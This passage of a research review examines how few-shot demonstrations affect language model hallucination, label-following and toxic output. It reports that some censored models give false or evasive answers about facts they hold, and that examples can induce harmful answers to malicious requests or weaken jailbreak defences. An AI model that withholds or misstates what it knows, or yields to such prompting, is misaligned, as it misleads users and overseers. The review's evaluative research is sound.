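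Lee and colleagues found something similar in another experiment, in which they changed only the order of the answers inside each demonstration, so both versions contained the same accurate facts. When the answers were in alphabetical order instead of random order, Llama 2 tended to list its own answers alphabetically, and gave about 1.5 more of them on average. On QAMPARI's test questions, its F1 rose from 12.9 to 13.6 and its precision fell from 25.2% to 23.5%. Only the fall in precision was statistically significant. Because Llama 2 gave more answers and a smaller share of them were right, it almost certainly gave more wrong ones.

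Precision here requires an exact match, so some of those "wrong" answers may only have been worded differently from the reference, but this affects both orders. The experiment provides better evidence than the known and unknown sets do that accurate demonstrations can increase false answers. The increase appears to come from a longer list rather than a lack of knowledge.

A third experiment gives the best support for the abstract's suggestion. Lee and colleagues kept the questions in the demonstrations fixed and showed only one of the correct answers to each. For a question about who has been president of the United States, that answer could be a famous president or a little-known one. They ranked the answers by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability, and treated the answers with the lowest perplexity as the best known. Llama 2's scores tended to rise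 on all three question sets as the answers in its examples became better known.

Llama 2 copied the format and gave one answer per question, so it couldn't raise its score by listing more answers. A higher score therefore suggests fewer wrong answers. It is less clear why obscure answers did worse. Llama 2 may have learned to invent plausible names, or to prefer obscure answers, which it is less likely to get right. Lee and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

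They also tried known and unknown examples on tasks that depend less on recalling facts. With six demonstrations, Llama 2 solved 33.1% of the GSM8K school maths problems after unknown examples, 32.0% after known ones and 36.4% after an even mix. The differences were larger on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on RTE was 72.2% with unknown examples and 79.1% with known ones, and on SNLI it was 62.7% and 68.6%. The sentences in these tests contain the information needed, so the lower accuracy with unknown examples is hard to describe as a failure to search memory. Questions that a model gets wrong may also be unusual or ambiguous, which would make them poor illustrations of the task.

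These comparisons help someone choose among accurate examples. None includes a prompt without examples, so they can't show whether using examples leads to more errors than using none.

### Truthful examples on censored topics

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* compares prompts with and without examples, and counts false statements and refusals separately. It tests open models from Chinese developers that often give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so the facts are stored somewhere in their weights.

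To make the demonstrations, the researchers had Qwen3 32B answer all 817 TruthfulQA questions and kept the 533 answers that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged correct. They did the same for a smaller Qwen3 model. They then placed 16 of a model's own correct answers, chosen at random each time, before each of 90 questions on censored topics. Gemini 3 Flash scored the responses for honesty from 0 to 100 and compared them with a list of established facts. The 16 examples raised the honesty of both models, although no example contained the censored facts.

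Qwen3 32B was more honest with 32 demonstrations than with none, but less honest than with 16. The researchers made that comparison on ten development questions, too few to identify the best number of demonstrations with any confidence.

As a control, the researchers also filled the prompt with the model's replies to random chat requests instead of truthful answers to factual questions. Honesty again rose considerably, so they attribute most of the benefit to a full context. A long conversation in the prompt seems to make the model less likely to refuse.

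The effect also appeared in three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Without examples, all three had honesty scores below 30. With 16 examples, they mentioned more of the established facts (higher *c*), made fewer false statements (lower *w*) and refused less often (lower *a*). This is the opposite of what we would expect if examples caused hallucination.

These models had learned to withhold facts stored in their weights. A conversation full of ordinary questions may undo that habit, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. The choice of test questions also made a large improvement more likely, because the researchers picked them from 960 candidates for being ones that Qwen3 32B answered especially badly.

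### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is one of the best-known open examples. Its developers, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), write in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". They advise users to leave out demonstrations, describe the problem directly and specify the format of the answer.

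Bad examples could explain this. Many standard demonstrations date from earlier, weaker models, and a short, clumsy solution might hold back a model that would reason better on its own. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most relevant solved problems from a collection of 114,000. They tested five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

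All five models did worse on both tests when given demonstrations, and accuracy fell further as the number of demonstrations grew. On AIME, one demonstration reduced accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three reduced it by up to 35%. The losses on GPQA were smaller, at 1–5% with one demonstration and 4–8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a small drop there could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all five models on both tests. Accuracy fell even in the two models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which are in the same style as the examples.

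Wang and colleagues give two explanations. A model may treat the new question as the same as the example because the wording is similar, and copy steps that don't apply, or it may fail to extract the useful method. In one case, the question was how to seat people in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbor on both sides. The example solved a different problem by listing every forbidden pair of neighbors. The same method would have worked for the chairs with forbidden groups of three, but the model applied a much stricter rule that no two people could sit next to each other.

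Another of their illustrations is weak evidence that copying caused an error. It asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example had split the same digits into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, although Wang and colleagues call it a misapplied shortcut. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, so it is either 0 or 22. It can't be 22, because one sum would then be 7, and any four of these digits add up to at least 10. The model may still have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason, and it also had to make sure that the number was even.

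Removing the example before the final answer recovered part of the lost accuracy. The researchers let the model write its reasoning with an example present, then deleted the example and asked for an answer based only on the question and that reasoning. This beat ordinary one-shot prompting but not zero-shot prompting. A longer procedure worked better: the model compares the example with the new question, notes which methods carry over, and then solves the question without seeing the example's solution. With this procedure, GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME rose to 48%, from 34% with direct answering. The examples evidently contained something useful, even though putting them directly into the prompt lowered accuracy.

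*Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of the everyday world, also reports lower scores with few-shot prompts for nearly all the models in the study. DeepSeek-R1-0528 dropped from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules of the altered world. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small non-reasoning model, fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules. Qwen2.5-72B stayed close to perfect.

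DeepSeek-R1-0528 is also one of the models that became more honest about censored topics after 16 examples. Accurate demonstrations can therefore help or hurt the same version of a model, depending on the task. The examples weakened its habit of withholding facts it had learned, but they added little on problems it could already solve and could interfere with solving them.

Shorter examples can also distract a model. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports an experiment that altered the inputs of demonstrations while keeping their answers correct, so that the examples no longer resembled the questions that followed. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, the altered examples lowered accuracy in every model family, in some cases to below the zero-shot level. Accuracy also fell on logic and maths problems. The drop was largest for smaller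 models, for harder tasks, and when more of the examples had been altered.

These tests measure reasoning and classification, so they are weak evidence about whether a model invents a birthday or a court case. They do show that an example can do harm even when its answer is right. A user who trusts a wrong solution to a maths problem is misled as much as one who trusts an invented fact. But it would be a guess to extend the losses on AIME to factual recall. Demonstrations helped GPT-3 and Gopher on factual questions, and none of these studies tested a reasoning model on both reasoning and factual recall while counting its wrong answers and abstentions.

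### Few studies count abstentions

Few of these comparisons report errors and abstentions separately, and some, such as *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, require answer formats that give the model almost no way to abstain.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, gave open and proprietary models multiple-choice questions from MedQA, based on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. One version of each question had an extra option for declining to answer, in a random position. Another version kept this option, but GPT-4.1-mini had identified and removed details needed to reach the right answer. The researchers prompted the models with no examples, and with several solved questions similar to the one being asked.

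The solved questions improved accuracy modestly on AMBOSS and marginally on MedQA, and barely changed how often the models abstained. Because every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, accurate examples appear to have slightly reduced wrong answers on complete questions. These are typical results across many models, and an individual model could behave differently.

The models' main weakness was answering when they shouldn't have. Human annotators examined a sample of the questions with missing details and judged abstaining to be the medically appropriate response in 78% of them. When the models abstained, the annotators agreed 71% of the time. But the models abstained in only 13% of the cases where the annotators thought they should.

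## Experiments with false examples, and evidence from inside the model

Accurate examples have mixed and often small effects on a model's errors, while false examples can have much larger ones, though not in every model or task. The way models use examples of any kind helps explain this difference.

### Inferring what kind of text comes next

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the documents models learn from usually keep to one subject and one format, so a model predicts the next word better if it can tell what kind of document it is continuing. They call this hidden kind of document a concept. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. When a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest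 probability to "Polish". An ordinary biography wouldn't switch from Einstein to Gandhi, but both lines fit the pattern of biographies.

In symbols, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

This is an average of all the concepts' forecasts, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. Each example multiplies a rival concept's weight, relative to the right concept's, by the probability the rival gives that example divided by the probability the right concept gives it. If the average logarithm of this ratio is *r*, then *n* examples multiply the rival's relative weight by exp(*n* × *r*). If *r* is negative, the rival's share shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate.

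Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, if each example reveals more about the concept than its odd format obscures. The jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is an example of this oddness.

The arithmetic in their proof also applies to false examples, though the proof isn't specifically about them. Suppose a model has learned about reliable quizzes, in which 90% of the answers are right, and unreliable ones, in which only 10% are. Before any examples are given, the model assigns a 99% probability to the quiz being reliable. Each right answer in the prompt then multiplies the odds of a reliable quiz by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine.

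| Demonstrations in the prompt | Probability that the quiz is reliable | Probability that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 89% |
| Three right | over 99.9% | 90% |
| One wrong | 92% | 83% |
| Two wrong | 55% | 54% |
| Three wrong | 12% | 20% |
| Three right and three wrong | 99% | 89% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the account's predictions. Accurate demonstrations make a correct answer only slightly more likely here, because the model already treated the quiz as probably reliable. They can't raise the probability above 90%, the figure for reliable quizzes. They help more when a base model can't yet tell that it is continuing a quiz. Consistently false demonstrations lead the model to continue with false answers, even though its knowledge of the right answers hasn't changed. Equal numbers of right and wrong answers cancel out.

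Of the prompts Lin and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA, the one written in a conspiracy theorist's voice led GPT-3 to give the fewest truthful answers. This fits the prediction about false examples.

The account makes the strong assumptions that the model fits its training text perfectly, that this text comes from a simple statistical process (a hidden Markov model), and that the concept behind the prompt occurred in training. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this structure. Networks trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and they were more accurate when the examples were longer or more numerous. In some settings, though, they did better with no examples than with a few.

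*AutoElicit* (2024) cites other researchers' finding that large language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that a forecast should not drift, on average, as the model adds its own predicted observations to the data. The researchers show that a Bayesian learner must satisfy it when the order of the data carries no information, and they conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The Bayesian account is safer as a source of predictions to test than as a description of what the network computes.

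### Random labels and flipped labels

The most direct test is to change only the answers in the demonstrations. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, did this on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as detecting hate speech or judging whether two sentences mean the same. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. The researchers used correct labels in one condition and drew each label at random from the permitted ones in another. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, and scored each in two ways.

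Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by 0–5 points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models generally still did better than with no demonstrations. Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source, most models lost 3–16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, as is usual. Demonstrations containing only inputs or only labels did about as badly as no demonstrations, or worse.

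Experiments with random labels can understate the harm from false examples, because a random label is often correct. With two possible labels, about half are right by chance. When Min and colleagues made every demonstration wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. Losses were also small because several models classified many of the datasets no better than chance even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. Averages also hide differences between tasks. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels alone lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points.

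In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google flipped a growing share of the labels in six two-way classification tasks, until every "positive" read "negative" and vice versa. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the flipping would keep its accuracy, while one that followed it perfectly would miss every question it had previously answered correctly.

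The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% when the example labels were correct to 22.5% when all of them were flipped. Following the flipped labels perfectly would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model mostly followed them. Small models' accuracy barely changed. The GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not clearly below it, so the Google researchers grouped even the largest of them with the small models.

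The two sets of results are compatible. Random labels follow no consistent rule, like the three right and three wrong answers in the table above, so a model can fall back on what it learned in training. Fully flipped labels consistently show the model the reverse of the correct rule. The experiments also used different models. The largest that Min and colleagues tested, GPT-3, did not fully follow flipped labels in the Google experiments either. The Google prompts also had 16 demonstrations for each label, or 32 in a two-way task, which is twice as many as Min and colleagues used and gave the models more evidence of the flipped rule.

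Two other studies had similar results. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually made the predictions of LLaMa and Falcon models significantly worse when the models had beaten chance with correct labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the label-flipping test with 1,000 test prompts per dataset instead of 100. Larger models were again easier to mislead, in both base and chat versions.

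Instruction tuning gives some protection against false examples, but not reliably. With every label flipped, the accuracy of Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. However, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the flipped labels closely, even though it belongs to the instruction-tuned InstructGPT family.

Following flipped labels isn't always a fault. The Google researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task, and large models lost little accuracy because they had learned the new convention from the examples. A user who labels 32 reviews and uses "negative" for praise may have made a mistake or may have defined the word that way, and the prompt alone doesn't show which. A model that follows the user's labels is marked wrong in either case if its answers are scored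 by the labels' ordinary meaning.

### Where the copied label comes from

When a model repeats a false label, the correct label may still be recoverable from its internal activity. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested this in *Overthinking the Truth* on 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. They used 14 text classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations per prompt.

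In their main condition, Halawi and colleagues permuted the class labels within each prompt, so that all examples of a class had the same wrong label. In a news-sorting task, for instance, all the sports stories might be labeled "Business" and all the business stories "Science". They compared this with prompts that had correct labels, and corrected for label bias in both conditions.

GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones. The gap tended to widen as the number of demonstrations grew. At 40 demonstrations, accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct. Random labels reduced accuracy more here than in Min and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the prompts contained more of them.

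Halawi and colleagues tested whether GPT-J had learned the false pattern or had merely been confused by the false examples, since either could lower its accuracy. In tasks with more than two labels, they counted how often it chose the particular wrong label that the permutation assigned. Relative to chance, that rate doubled over 40 demonstrations, which shows that GPT-J had learned the pattern.

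Halawi and colleagues then examined the model's predictions at intermediate layers. These models pass each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total. The model normally converts this total into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. They applied the same conversion after each earlier layer, a method known as the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

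In the early layers, correct and permuted demonstrations led to similar accuracy. The two diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, after which accuracy tended to keep rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. For GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. With permuted labels, the prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than the final one on all but one dataset. They call this "overthinking", since further processing makes the answer worse.

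The table gives average accuracy for three base models, with everything after a chosen late layer either intact or set to zero.

| Model | Correct labels, full model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late layers zeroed | Correct labels, late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 62.2% |

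GPT-J regained about 10 of the 28 points it had lost, while its score with correct labels fell by only 1.5 points. The other two models gained 2.7 and 0.9 points, each with a standard error of about 1.5, so the GPT-J result is the strongest of the three and not typical. The cut-off also matters. In GPT-NeoX, stopping five layers earlier beat the full model on 14 of 16 datasets, including two toy tasks.

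A further experiment tested which parts of the layers were responsible. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In GPT-J, zeroing only the late attention heads restored accuracy to 47.6%, almost the same as zeroing whole layers, while zeroing only the late MLPs left it at 38.0%.

Halawi and colleagues suspected that certain heads find earlier inputs of the same class and copy the labels that follow them. In a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, suppose that the demonstrations label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the model reaches "beet", such a head draws on the three "sport" labels and makes "sport" more probable. They scored each head by how selectively it does this:

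score = attention to labels of same-class inputs − (attention to all other labels) / (number of labels − 1).

They took the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores on the toy task, about 1% of the total, and set their output to zero. Averaged over the 14 real datasets, this shrank the gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. In the toy task, the five heads also raised the score of the false label far above that of the correct one, while random heads did not. These tests are good evidence that the heads cause part of the imitation. When only half the labels were false, however, removing the same heads closed just 15% of the gap.

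Halawi and colleagues tested whether GPT-J had simply learned a new naming scheme, with "sport" now meaning plants. They used film reviews and replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". If the model were only learning new names, its intermediate layers should give similar results with both pairs of labels. But those layers predicted the true answer more often than chance only with the meaningful labels, so the ordinary meaning of the labels does affect the prediction before the late layers override it.

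These results do not establish that GPT-J first settles on the truth and then suppresses it. Stopping early also improved accuracy on most datasets when the demonstrations were correct, so the late layers can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to false demonstrations. The film-review result also depended on wording, since four of 15 prompt formats showed no rise and fall in accuracy across the layers. Setting a head to zero can also disturb a network in ways unrelated to what the head normally contributes.

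All the tasks were classification, where the right answer is one of a few labels and each false demonstration contains the word the model then copies. By contrast, an invented court case or date of birth usually appears nowhere in the prompt. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and none had more than 20 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether similar attention heads matter when a current assistant writes a paragraph, or how far they play the same role when the demonstrations are harmful.

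### Evidence that is present but does not decide the answer

A model misled by false labels follows its prompt too closely. Models can also give unfaithful answers, which contradict or depart from correct information in the prompt. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies both problems in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper distinguishes rules, which specify how to respond, from evidence, which supplies the facts.

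They used matched contexts, pairs of prompts that are identical except for the content of the rule or the evidence. For example, one prompt might ask for output in JSON, a data format, and its partner for a bulleted list. In another pair, both prompts might contain the same passage, but with the year given as 2024 in one and 2029 in the other. Any difference in the model's internal state must come from that change.

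For each pair, Chen and colleagues recorded the difference between the two internal states at the last position of the prompt. They then ran the altered prompt, added the recorded difference to its state, and checked whether the next token switched back to the one produced by the original prompt. On average, it switched back in 98% of cases for rules and 81% for evidence. The rates were 8% and 34% when the added difference contained no rule or evidence, and 15% and 21% when it came from a mismatched rule or mismatched evidence.

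These rates show that information about the rule or the evidence reaches the end of the prompt in a form that the later layers can use. They don't show that the models follow rules 98% of the time or stay faithful to evidence 81% of the time, because the test covers one token and a typical answer has many. The test is also easy to pass, since adding the difference between two states to one of them reproduces the other at that point in the network. A high rate is therefore roughly what one would expect, and failures are more informative. For Qwen2.5-7B, the test recovered the original token in 71% of cases with evidence and 44% without it, which is a modest margin.

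Another experiment in the paper better supports the claim that a model can represent evidence without acting on it. Chen and colleagues took hallucinations that annotators had marked in RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers based on supplied documents, and restarted each answer just before the false fact. With the prompt intact, the models chose the fact that the evidence supported about 62% of the time. When the researchers blocked the attention heads from passing on information from the evidence, that share fell to between 8% and 14%. The evidence therefore influenced the choice, but in more than a third of cases the models still did not choose the fact it supported.

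They next measured how far the supported token lay behind its strongest competitor when the models failed. The average deficit was 5.4 in log-probability, which means that the wrong token was roughly 220 times as probable. Adding one more copy of the evidence's own contribution reduced the deficit by about 1.1, which makes the supported token about three times as probable relative to its competitor but is far too little to close the gap. With four copies, the models chose the supported token in 32.5% of these cases, compared with 5% for a random change of the same size.

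If *m* is the deficit and *S* is the support that each helping adds, the model should change its choice once the number of helpings exceeds *m*/*S*. With a deficit of 3 and a support of 1.5, the threshold is two helpings. This is only a first approximation, because the total effect doesn't stay proportional to the number of helpings. Failed rules had deficits of about 15, and even 16 helpings never made the models choose the right token.

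Chen and colleagues also swapped the labels in few-shot prompts for two classification tasks. The models gave the label that the examples implied in 79–85% of cases on film reviews, which have two labels, and in 66–73% on question types, which have six. When the researchers broke the pairing between inputs and labels, the rates fell to 42–54% on film reviews and 17–26% on question types. The pairing thus mattered a great deal to these newer models, in contrast to Min and colleagues' averages. Nearly all of the examples' direct effect on the answer came through the label tokens, and very little through the inputs. This fits with the heads that Halawi and colleagues found, which also draw on the labels.

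None of these experiments compares zero-shot with few-shot prompts for factual errors. They do suggest that a true sentence in the prompt doesn't guarantee a true answer, because its influence competes with everything else that makes another word likely. In one test, the prompt contained two passages that disagreed and marked one as primary. The models favored the primary passage's answer in only 28–35% of cases, compared with 20–26% when the prompt contained neither claim.

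### A model's own errors as examples

In a conversation, the earlier questions and the model's replies become part of the prompt for its next reply. They have the same question-and-answer form as demonstrations, although nobody chose them as examples. If the inference account is right, a history of wrong answers should make further wrong answers more likely.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. When asked about those false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of the claims therefore arose because the model had already given an answer and the most natural continuation was to justify it, not because of a gap in knowledge.

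Models also tend to do worse as a text gets longer, so the later errors in that result might come from length rather than from earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates the two effects. The researchers controlled the share of wrong answers in a long history and always measured accuracy at the hundredth turn, so that length stayed the same. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long histories but were still affected by the errors in them.

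With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This is the clearest sign in these studies that newer methods can remove the effect. But the test measured how well models carry out long tasks, so we can't conclude from it that reasoning also stops a model from defending an invented fact.

Wrong answers in the history still affected some widely used models in 2026. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports tests in which models attempted each problem 50 times, with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. If the mistakes had little effect, a model should usually solve the same problems with them as without them. On spatial reasoning, GPT-4.1's results with two wrong replies had almost no relationship to its results without them (a correlation of 0.13). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more consistent,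 at 0.52 and 0.73. These correlations don't show how much accuracy fell, since a model could lose the same amount on every problem and still have a correlation close to 1. In Gemma2 9B, a small open model, the correlation dropped from 0.30 after two errors to zero after ten.

*MM-Snowball* (2026) applies the idea to conversations about images and defines snowballing as an expected error that grows from one turn to the next. A model that describes a picture incorrectly in its first reply may later rely on that reply instead of the picture.

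Errors can also pass from one model to another. In a chain of model agents that each rewrite the previous one's output, a false statement can end up in a polished conclusion. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's ability to detect such statements fell by 21.1 percentage points over four stages, and that 23.7% of them were never detected. The false statement here is a source rather than a demonstration, so the mechanism may differ from the copying of labels. With the same tools, the share of false statements left in place was 42.2 percentage points lower when checks ran between stages than when they ran only at the end.

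## Controlled comparisons: examples and toxic or harmful output

False examples can make a model give false answers, and insulting or reckless ones might similarly affect its tone or advice. But most few-shot prompts contain only harmless questions with polite, correct answers. Very few published experiments directly measure whether such examples make toxic or harmful output more common than it is with no examples.

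### Ordinary, harmless examples

The toxicity of a prompt strongly affects the text that follows. Researchers usually test this with the sentence openings in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which are taken in equal numbers from sentences in four ranges of toxicity. According to *Scaling Language Models*, larger models in the Gopher family wrote more toxic continuations as these openings became more toxic, and they followed the opening's tone more closely than smaller models did. The effect levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. Without an opening, toxicity was low at every model size.

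Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested OpenAI's base model GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic openings from the same collection. The table gives toxicity probability, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25 generated.

| Model | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version) | 31% | 100% |
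| GPT-3.5 | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0.3% | 31% |

GPT-4's 0.3% is about four openings out of 1,200. Harmless demonstrations could therefore hardly make such a model less toxic in ordinary use, but a rise to even 2% would be easy to detect. The main toxicity comparison in *DecodingTrust* doesn't show whether demonstrations cause such a rise, because it varies the model's standing instructions and the openings, not the number of demonstrations.

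*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) applies the DecodingTrust prompts to newer open models. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 often continued toxic openings with toxic text, with toxicity probabilities above 98%, but the models generally continued non-toxic openings with non-toxic text. These percentages may not be comparable with those in the table, because the paper describes toxicity probability as an average score. Given both sets of results, polite examples are unlikely to make a model abusive. The evidence is indirect, though, because the models were completing partial sentences rather than answering a question after seeing solved ones.

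Adding demonstrations also makes a prompt longer, and Zhang and colleagues found that the toxicity of ChatGPT's responses varied with prompt length. If a study only adds examples before a request, any change in toxicity could come from the added length rather than the examples. Comparing the examples with unrelated neutral text of the same length would separate the two effects.

Some studies compare zero-shot and few-shot prompts on toxic language, but they test how well the model recognises it. In *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of work on comments by software developers, GPT-4.1 labeled 82% of comments correctly without examples and 78% with them. With examples it found only 20% of the toxic comments, no better than without them. A model that is poor at spotting insults may still never write any, so we can't infer from this result whether examples affect what the model writes.

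*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) is the most direct test of how harmless examples affect harmful output from safety-trained models. Mou, Zhang and Ye collected 1,442 malicious requests, including requests for toxic content, misinformation and dangerous information. They gave the requests to 13 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, both alone and after three examples chosen at random from the training data of Alpaca, a small instruction-following model. They conclude that few-shot demonstrations "may induce LLMs to generate harmful responses".

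If every example in a prompt shows an assistant doing what the user asked, a model may infer that the next request should get an answer too. This possible explanation would fit the account of in-context learning as inference about what kind of text comes next. The finding concerns malicious requests and doesn't suggest that three harmless examples make a model respond harmfully to a request for a recipe.

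An effect measured with three examples may also depend on which three they are. *SIA* (2025) reports a test of this on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, using questions about images. Each prompt contained two fixed safe examples and three unsafe ones. In one version of the test, the three unsafe examples were the same for every question. In the other, the researchers drew new ones for each question. The average safety score was about 70% in both versions, but it varied by 5.5 points either way in the first and by 3.45 points in the second. A difference of a few points between zero-shot and few-shot prompts could therefore come from an unusual set of examples.

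Adding demonstrations can also make a model refuse more or less often. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a safety test based on legal questions, reports that refusals stayed fairly stable for most models as the number of demonstrations grew. Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, refused more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused much less often with two demonstrations than with one, but its accuracy did not rise to match, so the second demonstration appears to have turned refusals into wrong answers.

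The effect of examples also depends on the instructions that accompany them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, found that demonstrations made safety prompts more effective when the prompts described the model as a safe assistant, and less effective when they defined safe answering as its task.

### Examples of safe replies

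The evidence on demonstrations chosen to reduce toxicity is better. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) gave chatbots unsafe messages and measured how often the replies were safe. The demonstrations came from ProsocialDialog, a collection of conversations in which one speaker says something unsafe and the other responds constructively.

For each new message, the researchers searched about 42,000 of these conversations for similar ones. One method, BM25, looked for shared words. Another, a dense retriever, represented each conversation as a list of numbers and chose those closest in meaning to the message. As a control, they also picked conversations at random. They put up to ten conversations in the prompt, the most similar first, followed by the new message, and the model wrote the next reply. For a sexist message, the prompt would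 ideally contain other sexist remarks and replies that objected to them.

The table shows the percentage of OPT-6.7B's replies that each of three automatic classifiers labelled safe. OPT-6.7B is a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, and it replied to about 1,000 messages from DiaSafety, a collection of remarks that tend to provoke unsafe replies. The researchers used the first classifier as their main measure.

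| Demonstrations | Main classifier | Hugging Face classifier | ToxiGen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 76.9% | 61.0% |
| Random | 68.3% | 82.7% | 64.5% |
| Shared words | 71.2% | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Similar meaning | 77.6% | 86.1% | 69.2% |

Ten demonstrations with similar meaning reduced unsafe replies by almost half according to the main classifier, from 42.2% to 22.4%, but by only about a fifth according to the ToxiGen classifier. All three classifiers rank the methods in the same order, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Randomly chosen safe conversations gave about half of the improvement on the main classifier. An instruction to be helpful and harmless, with no demonstrations, raised safe replies only to 62.1%.

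The demonstrations also made replies to harmless messages safer. On Commonsense-Dialogues, a set of everyday conversations, the share of safe replies from OPT-6.7B rose from 83.2% to 89.9%. Developers can't predict which messages will lead to unsafe replies, so demonstrations that helped with abuse but made ordinary conversation worse would be of little use.

Meade and colleagues still found substantial reductions in toxicity when they cut the pool from 42,304 conversations to ten. If a prompt has room for ten demonstrations and the pool contains only ten, every prompt includes the same ones and the search affects only their order, which made little difference in a separate test. So someone without a large dataset could write a handful of safe replies and expect some benefit, though less than from examples that closely match each message.

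The researchers then tested how closely each reply had to fit the remark before it. Swapping the safe replies among the conversations in a prompt didn't make OPT's responses less safe. Shuffling all the utterances, so that unsafe remarks could appear in place of replies, reduced safety the most. OPT may have learned only the general pattern that an offensive remark gets a constructive reply. Similarly, random labels often did little harm in Min and colleagues' classification tests. However, the retrieved conversations were on similar subjects, so a swapped reply may still have made sense.

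Meade and colleagues also used everyday conversations as demonstrations, which is the closest these studies come to directly testing how harmless examples affect toxic output. The safety demonstrations tended to increase safe replies more than the everyday ones did. This suggests that the everyday conversations gave weaker protection rather than causing toxicity, at least for these base models.

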